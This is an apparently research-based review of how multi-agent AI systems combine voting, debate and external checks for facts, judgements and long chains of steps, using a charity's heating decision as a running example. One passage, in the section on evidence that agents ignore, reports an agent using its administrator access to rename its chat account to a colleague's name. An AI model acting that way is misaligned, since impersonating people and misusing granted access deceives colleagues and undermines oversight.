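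When all three agents had read a false passage and then voted, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy.

For the charity, these results favour having the agents look up the date separately and vote before they compare notes.

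### Checking a claim against a source

A source check splits the text into claims, retrieves sources for each one, compares the claim with them, and decides whether to accept it. If the sources are inconclusive, the check should abstain. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, found that automated systems often have no stated standard for judging whether they have worded a claim correctly.

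Each claim has to make sense on its own. If the briefing reads "It ends on 31 March 2028", the splitter has to replace "it" with "the boiler lease", because a search for "the lease" may return the lease on the office. *Trification* (2025), which describes a fact-checking system, attributed three of the ten system failures it examined to ambiguous claims. One claim gave the episode count of a television series in which an actress had a role, and the system took it to mean that she appeared in every episode.

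The other seven failures came from the search. In three cases it missed relevant evidence, and in four it found evidence that contradicted the benchmark's answer. In one of those four, the benchmark marked the claim that Gregg Rolie is not a keyboardist as true. Rolie played keyboards in Santana and Journey, so the benchmark was wrong.

Retrieval has a large effect on accuracy. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine methods on four sets of claims. The best accuracy was 70% on scientific claims written by experts, but only 45% on one set of real-world climate claims. Replacing the evidence the systems retrieved with evidence selected by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On another set of climate claims, from social media, language models did worse with retrieved evidence than with none. The language models were all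 Llama 3.1 models, and the two specialised systems came from a contest with tight computing limits, so current systems may do better.

A retrieved source can also be wrong, out of date or a copy of another source. Suppose the charity's budget, insurance form and board minutes all give the old end date because someone copied it from the original lease. A checker that counts documents will find three for the old date and one amendment against it. The three copies should count as one vote, just as agents that share a mistake should count as fewer votes than there are agents. The checker should trace each date to its origin and prioritise the document that legally sets it, which is the latest signed amendment.

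How a checker combines sources can matter more than which sources it searches. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in academic papers. A rule that flagged a reference whenever any one database lacked it wrongly flagged 72.9% of genuine references. Flagging a reference only when every database lacked it cut this to 4.9%, but missed references that combined a real title with a wrong journal or other altered details. A tool that also looked for such contradictions detected 82.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the genuine ones.

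Confirming that a source exists is a much weaker check than reading it. In the Colombian study, a model judge examined 5,140 citations of laws and rulings in the models' written answers and found only 53.2% correct. Another 45.2% referred to a real law or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to one that did not exist. An existence check would have caught about one in thirty of the bad citations. In 91% of the cases they checked, legal reviewers agreed with the judge about whether an answer contained a bad citation.

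### Errors after the right source is found

A fact-checker can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through each step of a checker built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first gave it small collections of evidence selected by the benchmarks' annotators, so the search could hardly fail. The checker still made 62 errors on claims that the evidence addressed. In 56 of these, the model had all the annotators' evidence.

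One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) catalogued the errors that a small model, with 1 billion parameters, made when comparing claims with a source. The model accepted claims that merely shared words with the source, failed to combine facts from different sentences, and confused negations and dates. A lease that "ends on 31 March 2028 unless the customer renews" could easily cause several of these errors.

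Some of a checker's errors vary from run to run. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same check twice with identical evidence, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. A vote over repeated checks might remove some of these errors. Other errors are shared across models. In a separate test, at least seven of ten models declined to give a verdict on the same 26 claims, although the benchmark marked each one clearly true or false. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in that test was sufficient, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

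### When the sources do not settle the question

A larger document collection can make it harder for a checker to recognise that it lacks an answer. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the whole of Wikipedia or large web archives, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one set of Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on another, and from 65% to 36% on real-world claims. The archives lacked many of the web pages annotators had cited for the real-world claims.

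The Wikipedia losses, by contrast, came from claims that the annotators considered impossible to settle. On the 128 claims that the annotators' evidence could settle, the checker was right 101 times with either collection. On the other 65, correct abstentions fell from 49 to 14. The checker declared 48 of those 65 true or false, apparently because the full encyclopedia always contained something on the subject. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since the annotators could have missed evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia.

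Rules that force a checker to abstain can also discard correct answers. With the small collections, the safety rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of these had been correct, five went from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong both before and after. The most harmful rule applied extra scrutiny to claims about what someone had said. It wrongly included "35% of revenue goes to states" because it counted "states" as a verb.

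A system can also look for evidence against an answer before returning it. Wang and colleagues tried this on 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 100 of them wrong. They retrieved documents that might contradict each answer and asked the model again eight times. With neutral instructions, the majority changed on 12 of the wrong answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the right ones (3.6%). A changed answer is therefore a reason to withhold the original, but not to replace it.

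Wang and colleagues combined a version of this test that told the model to play devil's advocate with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. They used questions with known answers to set the threshold for answering. On new questions where all eight answers agreed, the system was wrong 13.4% of the time when it answered every question. With the threshold, it answered 55% of them and was wrong on 9.0% of those.

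## Which method suits judgements that have no single right answer?

A recommendation that the charity choose a heat pump can't be checked against any record, so reliability has to mean something other than usually being right. It could mean that the system gives the same verdict each time it runs, agrees with a named group such as the charity's staff, or accurately describes how that group's opinions divide. It could also mean that the system follows a stated rubric, such as "choose the option with the lowest ten-year cost". A builder has to decide which of these matters, because a system that does well on one can do badly on another.

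### A 60/40 split reported as 100/0

Suppose 60 of the charity's 100 staff prefer a heat pump and 40 prefer a new gas boiler, which would cost slightly less over ten years. One AI system always recommends the heat pump. Another picks a random staff member on each run and repeats that person's preference. A third reports the split and recommends nothing.

| Measure | Always recommends the heat pump | Repeats a random person's preference | Reports the split |
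|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs give the same output | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Verdict matches the preference of a random member of staff | 60% | 52% | No verdict |
| Split shown to the reader | 100/0 | 100/0 or 0/100 | 60/40 |
| Verdict follows a lowest-cost rubric | 0% | 40% | No verdict |

A majority vote becomes more like the first system as the panel grows. If the agents' preferences split the same way as the staff's, a vote of five agents picks the heat pump 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 agents picks it about 98% of the time. Adding agents makes the result more stable, but the reader still doesn't learn that 40 people disagree.

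Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, offer a way to measure what the reader loses. They take the squared distance between the reported shares and the true ones. For a report of 100/0 when the truth is 60/40, that is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)², or 0.32. Asking m people at random and reporting their answers gives an average error of

(1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) / m = 0.48 / m

The two errors are equal when m is 1.5. On average, the unanimous verdict therefore describes what the staff think better than asking one person at random would, but worse than asking two.

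Real panels do only somewhat better, even when they report their split rather than a majority verdict. Li and colleagues had 32 models label 1,000 items in each of three language-inference tasks, with 100 human labels for every item. The models' answers described the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels would. A different panel of 32 models, which judged whether online comments were toxic, did only as well as 1.5 human labels. Adding any number of similar models would not raise the language-inference figures above about 4. The shared errors that made Kohli's nine judges equivalent to about two votes also limit how well a panel can represent disagreement.

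Choosing panel members for their differences helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with less accurate models whose answers overlapped less with the rest. In all eight tests, they found a replacement that brought the panel's answers closer to the split among human answers and made its majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

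### Does debate change an agent's opinion?

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of AI models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys. The questions covered political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, and had no official right answer. Each committee consisted of copies of one model, three models from one family, or models from three developers.

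Each member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to one another for four turns in two-member debates and five in three-member debates. On each turn, the member received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position and not to agree without a substantive reason, or a neutral one with neither request. Along with each reply, the member recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now favoured. The other members saw only the reply.

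The table gives the results for two-member debates.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly turns | Strong agreement, hostile turns | Option changed since last turn | Final option same as first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 92.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% | 94.6% |
| Same family (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol) | 81.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 92.2% |
| Mixed (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) | 70.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 94.5% |

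Across all committees, including those with three members, members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. These labels generally matched the text of the replies. A model from outside the committees, which saw neither the labels nor the instructions, gave the same label to 82% to 92% of the replies it judged. Yet members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The instructions therefore changed how members responded to one another's arguments, but members rarely changed their answers to the survey question.

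Mixing model families made the disagreement more visible. Under hostile instructions, 43.7% of replies in mixed pairs leaned towards disagreement, compared with 12.0% in same-model pairs. But mixed pairs changed their answers about as rarely as same-model pairs did.

Members often changed their answers when they conceded a point. When a member reported strong agreement after a peer had pushed back, it switched options every time in committees made up only of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer. In one case, a member switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member had not considered.

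Qian also privately told one member of a mixed pair to oppose the other's main conclusion. The opposed member switched options in 7.7% of 300 cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debates ran without the instruction. After reading one of these forced arguments, Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its conclusion but endorsed its earlier reasoning less fully. Its endorsement of its own earlier statement averaged 5.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.76 after it read neutral filler of similar length.

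The study did not measure the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether a member that keeps its opinion is ignoring a good argument or resisting a bad one. Qian suggests that members rarely persuade one another because they start from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools, but this has yet to be tested.

Agents change position much more when they start from assigned opinions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about a contested moral or news question and assigned it to argue yes or no. The agents converged over three rounds, and their final positions were close to the underlying model's leaning. Both studies fit the idea that a model's initial opinion influences the agents' final positions more than the discussion does.

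### Juries of models and judges that debate

Developers also often use panels of models to judge how good a piece of text is. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a jury of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On one set of factual questions, the jury's agreement with human annotators was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 rose to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to overthink, so much of the gap came from the prompt. The test also did not measure judgements of taste, because the annotators were checking answers against a reference.

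A second test, closer to subjective judgement, compared rankings of several chatbots with the ranking from a public site where users vote for the reply they prefer. The jury's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the public ranking, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's. The jury also reduced the bias that arises when a model judges related models. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while the public ranked it fourth. But a ranking averages over hundreds of prompts, so a jury can match the public ranking and still disagree with people about many individual replies.

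In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two copies of a model, each with a different role, discuss which of two replies to an open-ended question was better. They counted a judgement as correct if it matched the majority view of three human annotators. Discussion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 61.3% to 63.8% and ChatGPT's from 53.8% to 60.0%. The test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to two and five more correct judgements. In a separate test with ChatGPT, giving both copies the same role removed nearly all the benefit.

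The human annotators matched their own majority only 71.7% of the time on average, even though each had helped to decide it. If the wider public were split 60/40 on a question, a majority of three randomly chosen people would favour the less popular reply 35% of the time. A judge can therefore lose marks on such a question because of which three people the researchers happened to ask.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (October 2025) ran a larger study of debating judges, *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They compared a vote among seven copies of a model with a debate of up to ten rounds among seven copies. Debate brought the largest gain on LLMBar, a test of judging which of two replies follows an instruction better, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77.8% with a vote and 81.8% with debate. The largest loss was on the BIG-Bench reasoning tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B fell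 from 81.8% to 74.0%. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, lower in 6 and the same in 1, with an average gain of only 0.3 points. Gemini, the strongest model, gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. The comparison was uneven because debate could use about ten times as many model calls as the vote.

Every item in these benchmarks had one answer that counted as correct, and the method depends on this in two ways. Hu and colleagues' proof that debate beats a vote assumes that each task has a single true interpretation and that at least one agent starts from it. Their rule for ending a debate early also counts how many of the seven judges are right after each round, and stops the debate once the distribution of those counts has barely changed for two rounds in a row. This ended debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one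 point. The rule can't be used on a question with no correct answer, because there are no correct judges to count. A builder could track the judges' verdicts instead, although the judges can also settle on a shared mistake. In these debates, they tended to end up either all right or all wrong.

Debate can also strengthen a bias unrelated to quality, such as favouring a reply for its position in the prompt. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that bias rose sharply after the first round of debate among model judges and that later rounds didn't undo the increase.

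### The "artificial hivemind"

A panel can represent a range of views only if its members give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models to the same question had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, while replies to unrelated questions usually scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the same company gave identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when their training overlaps.

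Some of that similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined replies from 43 of the original models and found that two replies with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models had the same idea. Part of the effect remained, though, since ordinary pairs of replies scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

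The ideas still varied little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies included a river. A vote among these models would almost always choose the river and discard less common metaphors, such as time as a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study collected a usable set of human answers, so it is unknown whether the models are less varied than people.

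A panel meant to represent a variety of views can have many models but few viewpoints. Many of the staff may care about the disruption of installing a heat pump even if no agent mentions it. Rewording the prompt can make the answers less concentrated. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to choose something other models wouldn't, the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Even if it had, there would be no reason to expect the new mix to match the opinions of a particular group.

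Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that model judges' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed. Some of that drop may be statistical, since replies that divide people tend to have middling averages, which leaves less variation to track. Even so, a judge's score is least informative for replies that divide people, where a single score also hides the most disagreement.

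### What to return instead of a verdict

The simplest alternative is to report the distribution, for example "three of five agents preferred the heat pump", and make clear that these are agents' opinions. The system should record the opinions before the agents reconsider them. When Shu asked judges to reconsider their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did after a full round of debate. Asking the staff is a better way to learn what they think. On every task tested by Li and colleagues, four people chosen at random would have described the split among people better than 32 models did, by the measure the study uses.

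Debate can also bring out considerations without settling the verdict. One agent could read the building survey, another the energy tariffs, and a third the minutes in which the trustees discussed moving. The system would then list the reasons on each side. It should collect them from every round, because agents stop repeating important facts as they converge. After three rounds on news questions, the GPT-4.1 agents that Wan and colleagues tested mentioned as little as 27% of the most important facts. For Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the figure was between 62% and 78% across both kinds of question. These figures cover only the last round, so the missing facts may still be in earlier messages.

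External verification can settle parts of a judgement, such as whether the heat pump is within budget and whether the supplier can install it before the lease ends. It can also test the arguments. If an agent claims that the building is too poorly insulated for a heat pump, the survey may show otherwise, and anyone who preferred the boiler for that reason can reconsider. A rubric helps most when it separates requirements like these from matters of taste, such as how much noise is acceptable.

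Once the system has checked the facts and listed the arguments, it can leave the choice to the trustees, who know how much the charity values lower emissions and will have to live with the result. Some jobs, such as screening thousands of online comments for toxicity, involve too many decisions to leave to people. The builder then has to choose whose judgement counts, write a rubric, and measure the system's stability separately from its agreement with that group. If the group is split 60/40 on a comment, no verdict can agree with more than 60% of its members.

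## Which method suits long chains of reasoning and action?

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step chain without a mistake only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Designers of systems for long chains therefore have to choose whether to check once at the end or after every step, as well as how to check. The reasoning tests in which voting beat agreement reached through discussion don't help with the choice of when to check, because they scored only final answers.

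In practice, errors don't compound as predictably as they would if they were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption but not an established law. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models err more often when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, which would make long chains less reliable than independent errors would. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths, and its results differ from the independence prediction in both directions. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts about 34%.

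### Checking the end or checking every step

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, any wrong step spoils the result, and a check accepts 95% of right work and 10% of wrong work. The system can either run the whole chain, check the final answer and start again if it fails, or check each step and repeat only the steps that fail. The table shows how often the returned answer is right and how many steps the system runs on average.

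| Length of chain | Right with no check | Right with a final check | Right with step checks | Steps run with a final check | Steps run with step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 12 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 36.6% | 84.6% | 89.9% | 243 | 106 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 0.04% | 34.6% | 10,000 | 1,062 |

For ten steps, it hardly matters whether the system checks each step or only the final result. At 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate per step, nearly every run contains an error, so almost every answer that passes a final check has passed by mistake. Step checks cut the error rate to about 0.1% per step, which is still too high for a chain that long. The comparison also favors step checks because it assumes that a step is as easy to check as a result, when it is often easier to test whether a finished program works than to judge a half-written part of it.

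A final check can also miss faulty reasoning when the answer happens to be right. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, give the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step is 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1), but the right-hand side should be 2(k + j). The conclusion is still true, so comparing it with an answer key would not reveal the error. Similarly, the charity's ten-year total could be correct if the draft left out a £900 repair but also overstated servicing by £900. The error would matter if someone used the servicing figure to negotiate a contract.

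### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to check every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, single models failed beyond about six disks.

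In the MAKER system, each agent made one move. It received the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position that would result. The next agent started from that position without seeing any earlier reasoning. For every move, the system collected replies until one answer led each of the others by k votes.

To see how reliable this rule is, suppose each agent is right with probability p and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote produces a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The sequence that the right answer wins is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its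 mirror image, whatever the value of w. One answer must eventually win, so

P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

P(all s steps are right) = P(step is right)^s

With p at 99% and k at 3, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, which leaves a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Raising k to 4 cuts the error rate to one step in 96 million and raises the chance of success to 99%, but requires about one more vote per step. The lead needed, k, grows very slowly with the length of the task, so a task a thousand times longer would need a k only one or two higher at the same p.

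Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They measured its error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that requires an error rate below about 0.36% per move. The system then completed the puzzle without error.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, instead of repairing it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The format rules also required each position to list all 20 disks exactly once. This is a simple external check, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal.

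The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It divides into obvious steps, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Their answers were short enough for a program to compare exactly. Longer answers would rarely match. If each agent made 1,000 moves, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, the total cost would be more than ten thousand times higher by the formula. Errors were also nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times.

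One move in the full run needed 18 votes. In sample replies, agents misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. They recorded different positions after it, so the system counted their replies as different answers and split the votes for that move.

In a later experiment on multiplication, agents also decided by vote how to split up the problem. They solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A short conventional program can solve both multiplication and Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so these experiments test a way of controlling errors rather than a better way of doing either task.

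### When agents keep getting the same step wrong

Voting at every step fails if agents are usually wrong on even one step. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right on a step and the wrong agents all give the same answer, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. The model made almost no errors on most of them but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Working one move at a time, it never solved the puzzle in 50 attempts. Voting until one answer led by three votes raised its success rate to 16%. A different model solved the million-move puzzle, but the comparison still shows that the number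 of steps reveals little about a task's difficulty.

Pushkin and Abbé's method starts with several independent votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, agents plan eight moves ahead, starting from either the current position or the one before it. The system discards plans that contradict moves it has already made, then takes a vote on the next move. Planning ahead helps because a wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the agent a chance to revise it. The method raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% on the 168-move puzzle and from 76% to 100% on a slightly shorter one.

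The check that triggers the extra planning still measures agreement, so it misses any step on which all the agents make the same mistake. Models differed largely in which moves they struggled with, which suggests that a panel of different models might avoid some of these shared errors, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test one.

### Comparing reasoning where it diverges

Voting at every step requires agents to divide a problem into the same steps, which agents reasoning in ordinary language rarely do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that lines up the agents' reasoning after they have finished. It splits each solution into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree in which agents share a path until their reasoning diverges. At each fork, a model called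 the auditor reads the shared path and the next few steps on every branch, then chooses a branch to follow.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas, and another counted seven people instead of six. Each solution reads smoothly as a whole, but the mistake is easier to see when the auditor compares the branches at the point where they split.

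Yang and colleagues tested groups of three agents on mathematics and general knowledge, using models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Across four ways of organising the agents, AgentAuditor was 3.2 points more accurate on average than a majority vote. A model judge that read whole solutions did slightly worse than the vote.

The difference was largest on school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of these cases and the judge in 7%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97% of the time and the judge 90%. On harder competition problems, AgentAuditor corrected 82% of the wrong majority answers and the judge 73%, but these percentages appear to represent nine and eight problems out of only 11. AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens to choose an answer, about 970 per question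 compared with 1,760 for the judge, because it didn't reread whole solutions.

Some of the gain comes from training the auditor on questions with known answers. On two sets of factual questions, an untrained auditor beat the vote by 2.5 and 1.1 points, and a trained one by 4.4 and 3.5. The gain was smaller when the agents were stronger. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote already scored 92% to 94% on school mathematics, and AgentAuditor added less than a point.

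An auditor can only select an answer that an agent has proposed. On the two sets of factual questions, when the vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83% and 76% of cases, respectively.

AgentAuditor's verdict is still an opinion, because the auditor sees only the agents' reasoning. When agents use tools, their records contain better evidence. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a model to combine several agents' work and instructs it to look for the steps where they diverge and compare what their tools returned. One run with a clear search result then outweighs several that reached a different answer by reasoning.

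### Step checks for proofs and code

Formal proof is the strongest kind of step check. A proof checker would reject the faulty third step in the proof about even numbers, although the conclusion is true. A system can then have an agent rewrite that step and run the checker again, repeating this until the whole proof passes.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik report that Hilbert, a system that organises four cooperating roles around the Lean proof checker, solved 99.2% of the formal mathematics problems in miniF2F. They don't say how the same models would do without the checker, so it's unclear how much of the success comes from checking and revising.

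When a sound check covers several steps, a pass clears all of them, but a failure shows only that at least one is wrong. Suppose a four-step proof fails a check of the whole proof. If a second check clears steps 1 and 2 and a third clears step 4, the error must be in step 3. Overlapping checks can therefore locate an error that none of them could locate alone. This assumes that a check may be inconclusive but never passes a wrong step.

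For code, a system can test each function as an agent writes it and then test the whole program. A failed function test narrows the search for the bug to a few lines, but someone has to specify what each function should do. The whole program still needs testing because functions that are correct individually can fail when combined.

When mathematics is written in ordinary language, another model usually checks the steps, and its checks may be much less strict. If a step checker had the same error rates as the model judges that Iyengar measured, which accepted about half of all wrong answers, the 100-step chain in the table would be correct 58% of the time instead of 90%. Those judges marked whole answers, so their error rates on single steps could be higher or lower.

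### How errors spread between agents

Agents in a team often divide the work instead of repeating it, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on equal budgets. The comparison used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair.

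In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns and reviews work, and a hybrid team also lets the workers exchange messages. The table compares how well these four types of team handled three kinds of error. Omitted context means an agent ignored something the team had already established, and numerical drift means calculation errors accumulated to more than 5%.

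| Structure | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Omitted context | Numerical drift | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 15.8–25.2% | 20.9–24.1% | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 11.2% | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 8.3% | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | not reported | 26.4% | 12.4% |

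Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures use token counts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average success rates in the table imply almost no increase for the three kinds of team whose agents communicate. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on success by itself once their statistical model accounted for other differences between the teams.

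These results also don't count against majority voting, because the independent teams didn't vote and the program that joined their outputs didn't compare them. A lead agent helped most clearly by keeping track of information that a single agent or an independent team tended to lose.

How far the agents could divide the work mattered more than how the team was structured. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a centralised team and to 17.0% with an independent one.

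In one example of the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned the lookup, an unnecessary inventory check and the crafting to different agents, and spent much of its budget on messages. MAKER also divided a strictly sequential task among agents, into much smaller pieces, but its agents passed on the complete position in a fixed format and the system took a vote before accepting each move. The failure on Minecraft therefore seems to come from how the teams divided the work and shared information, rather than from the fact that they divided it.

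### Evidence that agents ignore

An agent that takes actions can also change the outside world before anyone notices an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

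Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and none of the responses removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

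These findings favour a separate checker that compares the agents' current beliefs with what their tools have returned, since the tool results often already contained the evidence. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

The timing of the check matters too. A system can redo a calculation that fails a check, but restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't restore a changed account name or recall a sent message. Some current systems can repeat a payment after such a restoration. The system has to check actions like these before the agent takes them.

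## How can the three be combined, and when should a system escalate?

A system that used every method on every answer would spend most of its effort on answers that were already right. Most combined designs therefore start with a method that takes little computation, usually a vote, and escalate only doubtful cases to a debate or an external check. Escalation works only as well as the signal that triggers it. If the signal is disagreement, the charity's system would escalate the ten-year total, because every agent arrives at a different figure, but not a lease date that all five agents copied from an outdated lease.

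### Five arrangements and their assumptions

| Arrangement | What it assumes | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, then debate the split cases | Agents that agree are right, and discussion helps those that don't | Mistakes that all the agents share |
| Vote, then verify the winner | The right answer usually wins the vote | Wrong winners that pass; right minority answers go unchecked |
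| Filter by a check, then vote | The check rejects few right answers, and checking every distinct answer is affordable | Popular wrong answers that pass |
| Debate to produce candidates, then verify | Discussion turns up answers that no agent had at first, and the check is strict | Any of many wrong candidates that pass |
| Route by type of output | The system can tell a fact from a calculation or a judgement | Claims that go to the wrong method |

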